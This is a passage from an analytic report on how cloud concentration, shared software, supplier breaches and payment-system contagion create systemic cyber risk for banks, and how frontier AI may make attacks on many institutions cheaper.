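Providers argue that most banks would be less secure on their own. A large cloud company can employ more security specialists than a small bank has staff, and it can patch the software beneath its customers' virtual machines without waiting for each customer to act. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in computer processors that could let one program read another's memory. AWS said the same day that it had already protected all but a "small single-digit percentage" of its machines, while banks that ran their own servers still had to begin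 testing patches.

The benefit is large where the provider installs the patches. If a bank rents a managed database and the provider patches a flaw before anyone publishes it, the database is already protected when the flaw becomes public. But the bank doesn't get this benefit for its own programs or for the operating systems on its virtual machines, which it must patch itself.

Speed also carries a risk, because a provider that can update every machine in a day can also break them all just as quickly with a faulty change. Faulty software and settings caused widespread outages at Google and Microsoft in 2025. Providers can limit this danger by releasing changes to one zone or region at a time, but the last region then waits longer for security patches. Banks face the same choice between patching fast and testing first, but a provider's mistake affects far more people.

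Providers also say that they keep customers apart, so that a break-in at one bank doesn't give access to another. The Capital One case partly supports them. The intruder didn't break into AWS itself or get through the barriers between customers. But prosecutors said that she took data from more than 30 organisations, which she found by scanning for customers who had made similar mistakes. An AI agent could do that kind of scanning cheaply and around the clock.

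The providers are probably right about the average bank, and especially about small banks that struggle to hire specialists. But their argument is about the chance that a given bank fails, and it is little evidence about the chance that many fail together.

### Whether a second cloud helps

After the AWS outage, engineers debated whether customers should add more redundancy within AWS, spread across several regions or leave the public cloud (InfoQ, 2025). Machines that were already running stayed up, so Akamai, which sells competing services, exaggerates when it argues that spreading across zones offers "no protection" if one of a provider's basic services fails. Akamai is more convincing when it notes that many customers' emergency plans relied on AWS controls that were also out of order. A backup is therefore much more useful if its machines are already running when an outage starts.

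Using a second provider, or "multi-cloud", goes further. It can mean very different things, and some of them increase risk. Suppose each of two clouds has a 0.2 percent chance per year of failing, independently of the other:

- **The bank needs both clouds.** If the app runs on one and the ledger on the other, a failure of either stops payments. The risk doubles to about 0.4 percent.
- **Either cloud is enough, and switching always works.** Payments stop only if both fail at once. The risk is at most 0.0004 percent, or one in 250,000.
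- **Either cloud is enough, but switching fails one time in five.** The risk is about 0.04 percent, which is still five times better than with one cloud.

In the last case, the bank has reduced its risk by 0.16 percentage points. If the extra complexity has more than a 0.16 percent chance a year of causing an outage, the bank would have done better to stay with one provider. This could easily happen, because staff have to learn two systems of permissions, keep two copies of the ledger in step and apply every change twice. Each cloud also gives attackers another set of accounts and settings to probe, and an attacker may need only one of them to steal the data.

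Switching providers also becomes harder when many customers do it at once. If a provider with half the market fails, its customers may all try to rent machines from the others, which don't keep that much spare capacity. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members similarly said of AI services that concentrated computing capacity could limit firms' ability to respond to disruption. A bank can reserve capacity in advance, but then it pays for machines that are idle nearly all the time.

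British banks seem to have decided that full duplication isn't worth the trouble. The Stack's *Bank of England warns AI could exacerbate concentration risk* reports that technology chiefs no longer see the ability to switch between clouds as a "must", because large providers have proved resilient and the loss of a whole region is extremely rare. The loss of the Bahrain region weakens that argument, but it is mainly a reason to keep a copy in a distant region, which is simpler than running on two clouds and would have saved the data. Only a second provider, or the bank's own data centre, helps against a fault or attack that affects all of the first provider's regions.

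A bank can get part of that protection at much lower cost by duplicating only the essentials. It could keep a daily copy of its account records with another provider, under separate passwords, together with a basic system that can show balances and make urgent payments. UniSuper's outside backups served a similar purpose, although recovery still took about a week. If a bank needs to be working again within hours, it has to keep the basic system running and regularly practise switching to it.

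## Shared software and smaller suppliers

A bank that uses two cloud providers is still exposed if the software it runs on both has the same flaw. A bank that rents machines from Amazon, one that rents from Microsoft and one that owns its data centre may all run Linux, buy the same security program and use the same free code libraries. The European Systemic Risk Board notes that financial institutions often use identical or very similar technology, so a flaw in a popular product could lead to a cluster of successful attacks.

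### Shared code and shared services

Adrian and colleagues distinguish between firms that use the same technology and firms that depend on the same provider. In practice, the main difference is who fixes a flaw. Banks that use the same code each run their own copy and have to patch it themselves. The supplier of a shared service can fix it for all its customers at once, but an attacker who breaks in may also reach them all at once.

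IT departments and outside IT firms use the program N-central to monitor and control other computers remotely. They can run their own copy or use one hosted by its maker, N-able. On 31 July 2026, N-able noticed an intruder using an unknown flaw to take control of N-central without logging in, which let the intruder connect to the computers that N-central managed. N-able released a patch on 2 August and another on 6 August, after finding a related way in. It protected the copies it hosts on the same days, but customers with their own copies had to install the patches themselves. On 10 August, N-able's *N-central Security Update* (2026) was still urging some of them to do so, and warned that anyone who had waited more than a few days should assume an intruder might already be inside.

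N-able found only "a limited number" of affected customers. That may understate the reach of the attack, because one customer can be an IT firm that looks after dozens of businesses. New York's financial regulator issued an alert on 11 August that didn't name the product but matches this case. The regulator told firms to find out immediately whether they or any of their suppliers used the software, according to Cooley's *NYDFS Issues Real-Time Alert on Software Exploitation*. It later acknowledged that the flaw had affected some of the companies it oversees, Pape (2026) reports in *New York bank regulator says vendor flaw hit its firms*.

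Customers of a shared service also lose access when the supplier turns it off. N-able briefly disabled access to its platform in November after a researcher warned of new critical flaws (Jones, 2026, *N-able issues hotfix after researcher dumps PoCs in disclosure spat*). An attack on a network shared by four large Iranian banks interrupted digital banking and payments at all of them, although the banks found no sign that anyone had breached their databases (The Paypers, *Cyberattack disrupts services at four major Iranian banks*).

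### A flaw hidden inside other products

Shared code is hardest to repair when its users don't know they have it. Log4j is a free library that Java programs use to record what they do. A flaw in it, soon nicknamed Log4Shell, became public in December 2021. If a program logged text containing a certain kind of instruction, Log4j would fetch code from an address in the text and run it. An attacker could type the instruction into the username box of a login page, and the program that ran the code might be a reporting tool several systems behind that page.

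Most organisations had Log4j only because it came inside products they had bought, often through one library that relied on another. Google's researchers found that more than 35,000 packages in the main public collection of Java code depended on the flawed versions, but only about 7,000 used Log4j directly. Log4j's volunteer maintainers released four patches in December as people found further problems. A bank could install these in programs it had written itself, but for a bought product it usually had to wait until the vendor released a version with the new Log4j.

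The US Cyber Safety Review Board reported in July 2022 that one federal department had spent 33,000 hours responding to Log4Shell. The board expected vulnerable copies of Log4j to remain in use for a decade or longer, but it knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4j and found less exploitation than many experts had predicted. Log4Shell is therefore good evidence that a shared flaw can take many years to remove, but not that such a flaw will cause a disaster.

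### An update that broke every copy at once

Some software falls between shared code and a shared service, because each bank has its own copy but the maker can change all the copies. Security programs often work like this so they can recognise new attacks quickly.

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty data file to its program on Windows machines. The program runs in the most privileged part of Windows, so its failure crashed the whole computer, which often crashed again when it restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had disabled about 8.5 million machines, according to Microsoft's estimate, including some at banks in several countries. Withdrawing the file didn't repair machines that kept crashing, so staff had to fix many of them by hand. About 99 percent of the Windows machines with CrowdStrike's program were back online by 29 July.

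The 8.5 million machines were less than 1 percent of all Windows computers, but large organisations used many of them for important work. The European Systemic Risk Board cites estimates that the incident cost Fortune 500 companies, the largest American firms by revenue, more than $5 billion. Customers could delay new versions of the main program, but CrowdStrike sent data files like this one to everyone at the same time. It has since begun releasing them in stages.

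An attacker who took over such an update channel could do more harm than a mistake. In 2020 Russian spies hid a back door in an update to SolarWinds' network software. Up to 18,000 customers installed the update, but the spies then broke into only a small fraction of them.

### Why small banks depend on their vendors

Small banks are more exposed to their suppliers partly because much of the cost of security is fixed. The European Systemic Risk Board mentions staff, dealings with regulators and licences for defensive tools among these costs. Suppose a basic security team costs £500,000 a year. That is 0.5 percent of income for a bank that earns £100 million and 10 percent for one that earns £5 million. The smaller bank will probably buy security from a vendor, along with its core banking system and its app.

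A bank often can't patch a vendor's core banking system itself. If the system runs in the vendor's data centre, the bank has no access to the machines. Even if it runs on the bank's own server, only the vendor has the source code, and the vendor may refuse to support a system that the bank has altered. The bank can disconnect the product or complain, but otherwise it has to wait for the vendor to fix it. It may not be able to negotiate better terms, since some large suppliers have at least as much bargaining power as many New York state-chartered banks (Law360's *NY Banking Brief*).

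In July 2024, nearly 300 small Indian banks lost access to retail payment systems after a ransomware attack on one supplier, C-Edge Technologies. The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which runs those systems, had disconnected C-Edge to keep the attack from spreading. NPCI's *Interruption in retail payments* (2024), issued on 31 July, explained that the banks' customers couldn't use the systems while C-Edge was disconnected. NPCI restored the connection the next day, after an outside auditor had checked C-Edge's systems, and confirmed that the attack hadn't reached the banks' own infrastructure (NPCI, 2024).

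The 300 banks were about a fifth of India's cooperative and regional rural banks, according to *Small Indian banks back online after ransomware attack, payments authority says* (Kalra). But KPMG (2024) put the affected share of the country's payment volume at only 0.5 to 1 percent. The outage, which lasted only about a day, was therefore minor for India as a whole, but it could be serious in a village where everyone used the same cooperative bank. The banks had little control over the outage, because C-Edge, their supplier, had to clean its systems and NPCI had to decide when they were safe.

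### The Marquis breach

In the best-documented recent breach at a bank supplier, attackers stole data but did not stop any bank from operating. The supplier, Marquis Software Solutions, is a Texas company that provides marketing and compliance services to about 700 American banks and credit unions. On 14 August 2025 the attackers got into its network through a SonicWall firewall and stole names, Social Security numbers and account details. American Banker's *Marquis breach toll rises to 80 banks, 824,000 consumers* counted at least 823,548 affected customers at 80 or more institutions, based on disclosures by states and financial firms.

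Marquis gave a lower total of 672,075 in its own filing, listed in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notifications*. That total includes only 96 Maine residents, but a second filing, which Marquis made on behalf of its clients, lists 42,784. At most 96 of them can be in the first total, so if both filings are accurate, the breach affected at least 714,763 people. American Banker's figure is probably more accurate. SecurityWeek mentions an estimate of up to 1.6 million.

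Marquis discovered the attack on the day it happened but didn't notify the banks and credit unions until 27 October and 25 November, according to CU Times' *Breach affected more than 670,000, Marquis Software Solutions reports* (2026). Those dates were 74 and 103 days after the attack. A bank that doesn't know about a theft can't warn its customers or watch their accounts for fraud.

Security researchers linked the breach to a criminal group that had probably collected valid passwords from SonicWall devices before their owners patched them. Those passwords still worked after the patch unless the owners changed them, so patching alone would not necessarily have kept the attackers out. The breach did not require a frontier AI model, and there is no evidence that the attackers used one.

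A breach at a supplier doesn't always reach most of its customers. In September 2026 Jack Henry, one of the three companies that dominate core banking in the United States, said a data theft had affected fewer than ten of its client institutions (Pape (2026), in *Jack Henry refuses to pay extortionists after data theft*). How many of a supplier's customers a breach affects depends partly on the barriers inside its systems, so market share shows only the potential spread.

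Two months later, dozens of Irish credit unions learned that a software flaw might have exposed saved payment details, though not account balances (Ní Aodha, 2026, *Dozens of credit unions alerted to potential data breach following cyberattack*). Much larger firms were also affected that month. JPMorgan, Visa and Mastercard all blamed outside suppliers after an extortion group leaked data that allegedly belonged to their customers (Kovacs, 2026, *JPMorgan, Visa, Mastercard Cite Third-Party Incidents Amid Data Leak*).

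### Suppliers of suppliers

A bank's suppliers have suppliers of their own, and specialists call the bank's reliance on them nth-party dependence. The Marquis breach began at a SonicWall firewall and reached the banks through Marquis, which has since sued SonicWall, alleging gross negligence and misrepresentation (teiss' *Marquis says August ransomware attack impacted 672,075 individuals*). The attack in India began at Brontoo Technology Solutions, a partner of C-Edge. KPMG thought the attackers had probably entered through a badly configured server running Jenkins, a free tool for building and releasing software. An Indian cooperative bank could have studied its contract with C-Edge without learning that its payments depended on that server.

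Supplier registers omit some of these dependencies because they are compiled from contracts. Banks can use Log4j without signing a contract, so it wouldn't appear in a register even if every bank used it. A "software bill of materials" helps by listing a program's components. With accurate lists, a bank could have searched for Log4j on the day its vulnerability was disclosed.

The lists have gaps. An automated scan can overlook part of a library that a programmer copied into another program under a different name. A list goes out of date when the vendor releases a new version of the software, and a bank that rents a finished service may never receive a list. A list also doesn't show whether the program uses the faulty part of a component, so even a complete one can produce many false alarms.

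As part of its advice on frontier AI, New York's regulator has asked firms to map their dependencies and work with suppliers on risks further down the supply chain (Greenberg Traurig's *NYDFS Issues Dual Guidance on Heightened Cybersecurity Threats, Frontier AI Risks*). In September it also told them to look for single providers that support several critical functions (Pape, 2026, *New York tells banks to find their single points of failure*). Even incomplete maps should speed up the response to a new flaw. But each bank sees only its own supply chains, so 50 banks could each map a dependence on the same small company without knowing about the others.

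### One discovery, many targets

Criminals were using one flaw against many firms before frontier AI models could help them. On 27 May 2023, during an American holiday weekend, the criminal group Cl0p began stealing data through an unknown flaw in MOVEit Transfer, a program that companies use to send large files. Its maker, Progress Software, released a patch four days later. The security company Emsisoft eventually counted more than 2,700 affected organisations and about 96 million affected people.

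Many victims had never used MOVEit themselves. The American bank Flagstar lost data on about 837,000 customers because its supplier Fiserv used MOVEit. Deutsche Bank, ING and two other German banking brands lost customer data through one company that helped people switch accounts. The thefts were widespread but not systemic, because Cl0p did not lock any systems in this campaign and payments continued.

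A capable model could make such campaigns cheaper. The cost of attacking n banks through a shared flaw is roughly

total cost = cost of finding the flaw and building an exploit + n × cost of adapting it to one bank

Suppose the first part costs £200,000 and each adaptation costs £20,000. Attacking one bank costs £220,000 and attacking 100 costs £2.2 million. If a model cuts the cost of each adaptation to £200, attacking all 100 costs £220,000, the same as attacking one did before. These numbers are hypothetical, but systemic risk could rise sharply in this way even if models got no better at finding new flaws. Adrian and colleagues worry that attackers could use the same weakness against many institutions within a short time.

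Some of those attacks would fail, because banks run different versions with different settings and defences. Log4Shell affected only version 2 of Log4j, so some neglected programs that still used version 1 were not vulnerable to it. CrowdStrike's faulty file did not affect Macs, Linux machines or computers that were switched off at the time.

Together, these differences can reduce the number of banks an attacker gets into. Suppose 80 of 100 banks use a product, 60 percent of those have a vulnerable version, and an attacker can reach half of the vulnerable copies. That leaves 24 banks. In the ExploitGym tests, about 29 percent of Mythos Preview's working exploits still worked after the researchers switched on standard defences. If the same share of attacks succeeded here, the attacker would get into about seven banks. But that average could be misleading if the defence is a standard setting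 in the product. It may then stop the exploit at nearly every bank or at none, so the number of banks breached is more likely to be close to zero or close to 24. A shared service offers even less variety, because its customers often run on the same version with the same settings.

Attacking many banks also makes it harder to stay hidden. If each of 100 banks independently had a 5 percent chance of noticing the attack in time to warn the others, the chance that at least one would notice would be over 99 percent. N-able found the N-central flaw because its monitoring service detected odd activity at a single customer. But a warning helps other banks only if they can act on it before the attacker reaches them. New York's regulator alerted firms to a file transfer vulnerability, apparently the one in MOVEit, on 2 June (JD Supra's *NYDFS circulates security advisory about file transfer vulnerability*),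 six days after the thefts began.

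## How an attack spreads through payments, funding and confidence

Cl0p stole data from thousands of organisations without interrupting payments. An attack that stopped one large bank from making payments would hit fewer firms directly but could do the financial system more harm. Banks pay each other largely with money they received the same day, so one bank's missing payments can delay another's.

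### Stolen data, stopped systems and false balances

How far an attack spreads depends on what the attacker does. *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2020) uses the usual security division of attacks into those on confidentiality, availability and integrity.

A data theft, such as the one at Marquis, breaches confidentiality. An affected bank may have to compensate customers and may lose some of them, but it can still make payments and its records are still correct.

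An attack on availability shuts down a bank's systems. The bank can't pay anyone, but everyone agrees on what it owes, and it can send the delayed payments once its systems work again. Until then, other banks can borrow to cover the payments they haven't received. The damage depends mostly on how long the outage lasts.

An attack on integrity changes the records themselves. Suppose an attacker alters 10,000 of a bank's ten million account balances. The bank doesn't know which ones are wrong, so it can't trust any of them. Recent backups could contain the same false figures, since financial firms took more than half a year on average to identify a breach, according to an IBM finding cited by Eisenbach and colleagues. The bank would then have to restore an older copy and rebuild later transactions from the records of customers and other banks, some of whom will disagree.

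The bank also has good reason to stop paying while it checks. Payments on Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments, are final, so a bank that pays out on a false balance can't simply take the money back. A central bank can lend to a bank short of cash, but a loan doesn't establish what the bank owes or whether it is solvent. Eisenbach and colleagues suggest that the authorities might have to declare a bank holiday, closing banks long enough to repair the records.

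An outage can raise the same doubts. After a ransomware attack, other firms often refuse to reconnect to the victim until someone shows that its systems are clean, even if the attacker changed nothing.

### One silent bank among five

A bank that loses its systems can often still receive money, because the central bank credits its account when other banks pay it. But only the affected bank can order payments out of that account, so the money builds up there.

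Suppose five banks, A to E, settle each payment individually at the central bank. Today A owes £50 million to B, £30 million to C and £20 million to D, and each of them owes A the same amount back. D also owes C £15 million, C owes E £15 million and E owes D £15 million. On a normal day, every bank ends with the cash it started with.

This morning an attack leaves A able to receive payments but not send them. The table shows where the cash ends up, in millions of pounds, if banks can pay part of what they owe and C pays A before it pays E.

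| Bank | Cash at start | Cash at end, no reaction | Cash at end, D holds back | Cash at end, central bank lends C £10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (attacked) | 40 | 140 | 130 | 140 |
| B | 60 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 25 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| E | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Payments that B, C, D and E fail to make | – | 15 | 50 | 0 |

If the other banks carry on as usual, A takes in £100 million and ends the day with £140 million of the system's £150 million. B loses the most but has enough to cover its payments. C has £20 million, gets £15 million from D and owes £45 million, so it underpays E by £10 million. E has no dealings with A, yet it runs out of cash and underpays D by £5 million. D makes all its payments but has no cash left.

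D might notice that A's money is missing and protect itself by holding back the £15 million it owes C, which economists call liquidity hoarding. This is sensible for D, which ends the day with £10 million in hand, but C can then pay A only £20 million and E nothing, and E can pay D only £5 million. The four healthy banks now leave £50 million unpaid, over three times as much as before.

If the central bank lends C £10 million before D reacts, all four healthy banks can pay in full. If it waits until D has held back payments, C needs £25 million. Either way, C must have collateral to borrow against, and A's own £100 million stays unpaid, including any wages that A's customers were sending.

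The shortfall is much larger on the second day because B, C and D have already used their own cash to absorb most of the first day's loss. If the central bank lent C the £10 million and the same payments fall due the next day, B will be £40 million short, C £30 million and D £15 million, so they will need another £85 million.

If the other banks stopped paying A at the start of the first day, none of them would run short, so an early warning can do as much good as a loan. Heijmans and Van der Woerd (2025) found that someone monitoring a large-value payment system can detect an outage at a large bank within 10 minutes, but that the outage can create a high level of risk within 30. That leaves about 20 minutes to decide what to do and tell everyone. Outages at smaller banks can take more than half an hour to detect, but seldom become as dangerous.

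### Simulations of American payments

Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee ran a similar exercise using the actual payments banks made over Fedwire in 2018, about $2.8 trillion a day, and the reserves each bank held at the Federal Reserve every evening. The five most active banks sent nearly half of the total. For each day of the year, the researchers assumed that one of those five could receive payments but not send them, and recalculated how much every other bank would have had left in reserves.

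An earlier version of *Cyber risk and the U.S. financial system* counted a bank as impaired if its reserves ended the day more than two standard deviations below their average for the previous 30 days. It estimated that an attack on one of the five most active U.S. banks would impair only 6 percent of institutions on average, but that these would hold 38 percent of the banking system's assets, excluding the attacked bank. Damage tends to spread among the largest banks because they pay each other so much. The published version (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2022) puts the average at 31 percent.

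A bank can count as "impaired" and still have enough cash to pay a great many bills. One that usually ends the day with $10 billion, give or take $1 billion, would be impaired at $7.9 billion. The researchers used this threshold because they couldn't see how much cash each bank actually needed. The 31 percent is therefore the share of banks, weighted by size, that would end the day with unusually little cash, and it is a poor measure of how many would be unable to pay.

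In another version, banks stopped paying for the rest of the day once their net outflow exceeded its highest level of the year. This only slightly increased the number of impaired banks, but the unsent payments could exceed 2.5 times daily US GDP. The comparison with GDP is a little misleading, since Fedwire normally carries roughly 30 times daily GDP and most of the missing payments were transfers between banks. Still, the result matches the five-bank example, where hoarding left D with more cash and many more unpaid bills.

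The researchers also used confidential customer lists to pick a company that manages data and systems for several large and medium-sized banks, and assumed that none of its clients could send payments. Banks with 60 percent of the system's assets, including the clients themselves, became impaired. This is the closest of these simulations to the failure of a shared cloud provider. It probably overstates the first-day effects of an ordinary cloud outage, because some clients would keep running or find another way to pay. But it also assumes that every other bank works normally, and a large cloud outage might disrupt some of them too.

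An attack on several small banks at once could also impair a large one. On 23 of the year's 250 business days, stopping a well-chosen group of banks with less than $10 billion in assets each would have impaired at least one of the top five. The group needed 24 banks on average. When the researchers included the American branches of foreign banks, which are often small but make large payments, such a group existed on 180 days and typically needed only two members. An attacker would have trouble choosing the right banks, because the researchers did so with hindsight and complete payment data. But AI tools would also meet the weakest defences at small banks.

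The length of the disruption makes a large difference, as it did in the example. Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2025) repeated the exercise with 2020 data in *When It Rains, It Pours*. The other banks' total shortfall was $160 billion after one day and about $1.5 trillion after five.

### A real attack on a bank technology provider

These simulations leave out most of what people would do to keep payments moving. *The Propagation of Cyberattacks Through the Financial System* (Kotidis and Schreft, 2023) measures those responses in a real attack on a company that more than 50 American banks and other institutions used to send Fedwire payments. When the company discovered the attack, it took its own systems offline, and its customers lost their usual connection. The paper doesn't name the company or give the date or length of the attack, because the data are confidential.

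Staff at the affected banks could still type payments into a Fedwire website or phone them in, usually no more than three per call, but only if the bank had arranged authorisation in advance. Many banks were slow to switch. On the first day of the attack, only 74 percent of the provider's customers sent at least one payment, when 93 percent would have done so on a normal day. Compared with banks that didn't use the provider, they sent 33 percent fewer payments, worth 46 percent less.

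Banks that did not use the provider then received less money than expected. The more a bank normally relied on payments from the provider's customers, the more its receipts fell. Small banks became more likely to borrow from the Federal Reserve's discount window, which lends to banks against collateral. Some larger banks borrowed in the market, and the largest drew on their reserves. C's problem reached E in the same way in the example, but unlike E, these banks found the cash.

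The disruption spread no further, partly because the Federal Reserve kept Fedwire open late. The provider's customers sent 13 percent of the first day's value after the normal close, and the banks that had been waiting for money used the extra time to catch up. The customers also sent their largest payments first, which kept more cash moving.

In total, the attack held up 0.32 percent of the value of Fedwire payments on the first day. Without any fallback, it would have held up 0.7 percent. Kotidis and Schreft (2025) also conclude in the published version of *The Propagation of Cyberattacks through the Financial System* that large banks coped better, whereas the earlier draft had found that size made no difference.

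The case confirms the mechanism in the simulations and shows that simple preparations can more than halve the initial damage. It is weaker evidence about a bigger attack. The total was so small mainly because the largest American banks didn't use this provider. Phoning in payments three at a time may work for 50 banks but probably not for 1,000, or for one bank that sends hundreds of billions of dollars a day. The customers also couldn't keep a second provider in reserve, because competing systems don't work together and buying two is too expensive.

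### When depositors and lenders withdraw

Banks can lose deposits they already hold, as well as the payments they were expecting. Duffie and Younger (2019), in *Cyber Runs*, consider what would happen if companies and investment funds withdrew their deposits because they feared being locked out of their accounts. Such a run could spread to banks that nobody had attacked. A company treasurer who hears that Bank A is under attack may think that Bank B is next, or that other treasurers will think so, and loses little by moving the company's money out of Bank B first.

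Duffie and Younger studied twelve of the largest American banks, which together held over $2.8 trillion of these wholesale deposits in 2018. The banks' reserves and easily sold assets, such as government bonds, covered 78 percent of the deposits, but only about 50 percent at custody banks, which look after securities for investors. In an "adverse" scenario, half of the deposits left within 30 days, and a typical large bank still had plenty of cash. In a "severe" scenario, three-quarters left, and the bank fell moderately short because it couldn't sell its assets fast enough, though it could have borrowed against them.

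They conclude that the largest banks would probably survive but that payments might not keep flowing. Depositors could move their money to funds that hold government debt, but those funds aren't connected to the payment system and can't run a company's payroll. The banks would have fewer reserves to pay each other with and more reason to hoard them. Several banks hoarded reserves on 11 September 2001, when the attacks in New York damaged banks' offices and communications.

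The severe scenario seemed extreme in 2019 but looks less so now. On 9 March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits. The run showed how fast depositors can leave when their banking is online, although it had nothing to do with a cyberattack and the bank had unusually large, uninsured depositors and heavy losses on its bonds.

An attack can also slow a run, because people can't withdraw money from a bank whose systems are down. Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee point out that this weakens the usual advantage of withdrawing first. The run may instead hit parts of the bank that still work, or healthy banks where people can still withdraw.

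IMF staff found in 2024 that no significant cyber run had happened, though smaller American banks had seen "modest and somewhat persistent" deposit outflows after attacks, according to Blueprint's *Rising cyber threats pose serious concerns for financial stability*. In the closest case, which Duffie and Younger mention, depositors ran on Bulgaria's largest domestic bank in June 2014 after emails falsely claimed that it was short of cash. There was no break-in, but the claim was easier to believe because the authorities were dealing with the failure of another bank at the time. AI has since made convincing fakes much cheaper to produce.

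Newer models treat trust more explicitly. *Modeling Trust and Liquidity Under Payment System Stress* (Amouzgar, 2026) simulates customers and shops during card outages. Each failed payment reduces trust in the system, customers avoid the payment channel that failed, and they withdraw money only once they pass a threshold. In such a model, the strain on banks can continue after engineers have fixed the fault. But the size of that strain depends on how the simulated customers behave, and there are few measurements from real outages to check that behavior against.

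*Cybersecurity and financial stability* (Anand, Duley and Gai, 2026) models the bank's side and finds that spending more on keeping attackers out makes a successful attack less likely but can leave the bank less able to withstand one. A bank that looks only at how often it is breached could therefore become more fragile even as breaches become rarer.

### Four disruptions that stayed contained

Four recent disruptions show what has kept the later steps from happening. Two were ransomware attacks and two were technical failures.

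On 31 January 2023 criminals attacked ION, a company whose software processes derivatives trades for banks and brokers. Several European and American firms had to process trades by hand, and one of them, StoneX, couldn't carry out its normal checks on payments, as Kotidis and Schreft note. The American derivatives regulator had to delay its weekly report on traders' positions because firms couldn't supply the data. But the exchanges and clearing houses kept working, so firms could still send them trades. Processing trades by hand was slow, but it was enough because only a few dozen of ION's clients were affected.

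In November of that year, ransomware hit the New York brokerage of ICBC, China's largest bank. The brokerage settled US government bond trades for other firms. BNY Mellon, the bank it settled through, disconnected it, and messengers reportedly carried settlement details across Manhattan on a USB stick. Trades that the brokerage couldn't complete left it owing BNY Mellon $9 billion, many times its own capital. Clients moved to other brokers. The brokerage's parent sent enough money to cover the debt, but a smaller firm without a rich parent might have failed that week.

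There was a precedent in 1985, when a software failure left the Bank of New York unable to deliver securities it had promised, and the Federal Reserve lent it $23 billion. Lending worked in both cases because nobody seriously doubted what the borrower owned and owed.

The other two failures were at central banks, where a loan cannot replace a failed system. On 14 August 2023 a technical fault stopped the Bank of England's settlement service and delayed CHAPS payments, including some for house purchases. The Bank restored the service the same day, and ordinary card and phone payments could continue in the meantime.

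On 27 February 2025 a hardware fault stopped TARGET, the eurozone's equivalent, for much of the day. Some people received wages and benefits late. The European Central Bank restored the system and kept it open into the evening so that banks could finish the day's payments. Adrian and colleagues cite both failures as evidence that operational problems can spill over into core markets. The effects lasted only hours, though, and banks had no reason to suspect each other.

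All four cases left trustworthy records, and nobody was trying to prevent recovery in the two central bank failures. An intruder still inside a settlement system could stop it again after staff restored it, or alter data so that staff didn't dare restart it, but none of these cases tested recovery under those conditions.

### Whether an attack needs a crisis to become systemic

The good outcomes fit an argument that Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, has made for a decade. In *Cyber risk as systemic risk*, Danielsson, Fouché and Macrae (2016) argue that financial crises come from excessive risk-taking, and that a cyberattack can trigger one only if the system is already fragile. They imagine that a country's cash machines, or even its whole payment system, fail for a few days. In normal times people would be annoyed but would expect the service to return. The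 same failure on 1 October 2008 might have caused a collapse, because people were already turning their deposits into cash, and Britain and the eurozone were perhaps hours from running out of it.

An attacker would therefore need great luck, a way to create panic, or enough patience to keep hidden access for years. Danielsson and colleagues thought only the largest states had the resources for this. Those states could do similar damage by threatening trade or seizing foreign assets, so they might not need a cyberattack.

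The American payment data support the idea that an attack's timing matters. Eisenbach and colleagues found that an attack on one of the top five banks in late February or early March 2020, as the pandemic reached financial markets, would have had about 50 percent more impact than in the rest of the year. Banks were making more payments then, and a larger share went through the top five. But the simulated attack also did considerable damage on quiet days, which fits less well with the claim that an attack in normal times is almost harmless to the system.

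Cheaper attacks weaken the assumption that a serious attack will rarely coincide with a financial crisis. Danielsson and colleagues estimate that countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have a systemic crisis about once every 42 years. Suppose that each crisis includes three months in which a serious attack could make it much worse. If about one serious attack succeeds each year, at a random time, the chance that at least one falls in those three months is 22 percent, so this would happen about once in 190 years. With ten successful attacks a year, the chance rises to 92 percent, or about once in 46 years. An attacker with perfect timing could hit every crisis, which is only slightly more often, at once in 42 years. Attackers with enough attempts therefore don't need good timing, although ten attacks a year that could each stop a major bank would be far more than anyone has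 seen.

AI could also make it easier to time an attack for a crisis. In 2016 an attacker who wanted to strike during a crisis had to break in early and stay hidden, perhaps for years. An attacker who can find a new way in within days can wait for the crisis before breaking in. Banks would have to improve their defences just as much to cancel this advantage, and in a crisis their managers are busy with other things.

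Danielsson now gives the danger more weight. The slides *Artificial Intelligence* (Danielsson, 2026) list four systemic weaknesses connected with AI, and the first is cyberattacks that coincide with stress. Danielsson argues that attackers can use public signs such as market volatility to predict stress, and that a state can cause it by first spreading a false report about a bank or disabling a smaller institution. If so, an attacker isn't limited to one opportunity every 42 years. Each attack that the system absorbs may also make the authorities overconfident, when the same attack would do more harm in a crisis.

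Central banks can offset some of this. Eisenbach and colleagues found that the potential impact began to fall in the second week of March 2020, when the Federal Reserve was supplying banks with large amounts of cash. Banks with more reserves can cope better with a missed payment, as B could in the example. But Danielsson notes that an attack on the payment system itself could prevent emergency cash from reaching the banks that need it.

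The claim that an attack can't start a crisis by itself assumes that people will believe the disruption is temporary. They had good reason to during the British and European outages, which ended within a day. They would have less reason to if a large bank couldn't tell its customers what was in their accounts or say when it would know. An attack is therefore probably most likely to cause a crisis in an otherwise healthy system by falsifying a major bank's records.

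## What systemic-risk analyses have found

Four institutions published five substantial assessments of these dangers between June and September 2026. All five conclude that frontier AI raises systemic cyber risk, mainly because attackers could use one flaw against many financial institutions before anyone fixes it. None estimates how likely a financial crisis has become.

| Analysis | Question | Method | Main finding | Weakest point |
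|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adrian and colleagues (IMF staff, June) | How does AI change cyber risk to financial stability? | Review of capability tests, security companies' data and existing rules | Scale across shared technology matters more than new kinds of attack | Leans on companies' own figures and has no loss estimate |
| European Systemic Risk Board (July) | Do frontier models raise systemic risk in the EU? | Expert judgement and three invented scenarios | A structural increase in risk that no existing framework fully addresses | Little data on real attacks |
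| Bank of England (July) | Will attackers or defenders gain more, and what follows for Britain? | Capability tests, a survey and three indicative scenarios | It depends on technical progress, attackers' access and how fast firms make repairs | No probabilities for the scenarios |
| Aldasoro and colleagues (BIS, July) | Do the new models call for a rethink of how robust financial infrastructure is? | Economic reasoning, with counts of flaws, bug fixes and share prices | Costs are uneven and may favour attackers | The data fit several explanations |
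| Crisanto and colleagues (BIS, September) | Are existing cyber rules still adequate? | Comparison of how authorities in eleven jurisdictions responded | The foundations hold, but firms must apply them much faster | Compares policies, not their results |

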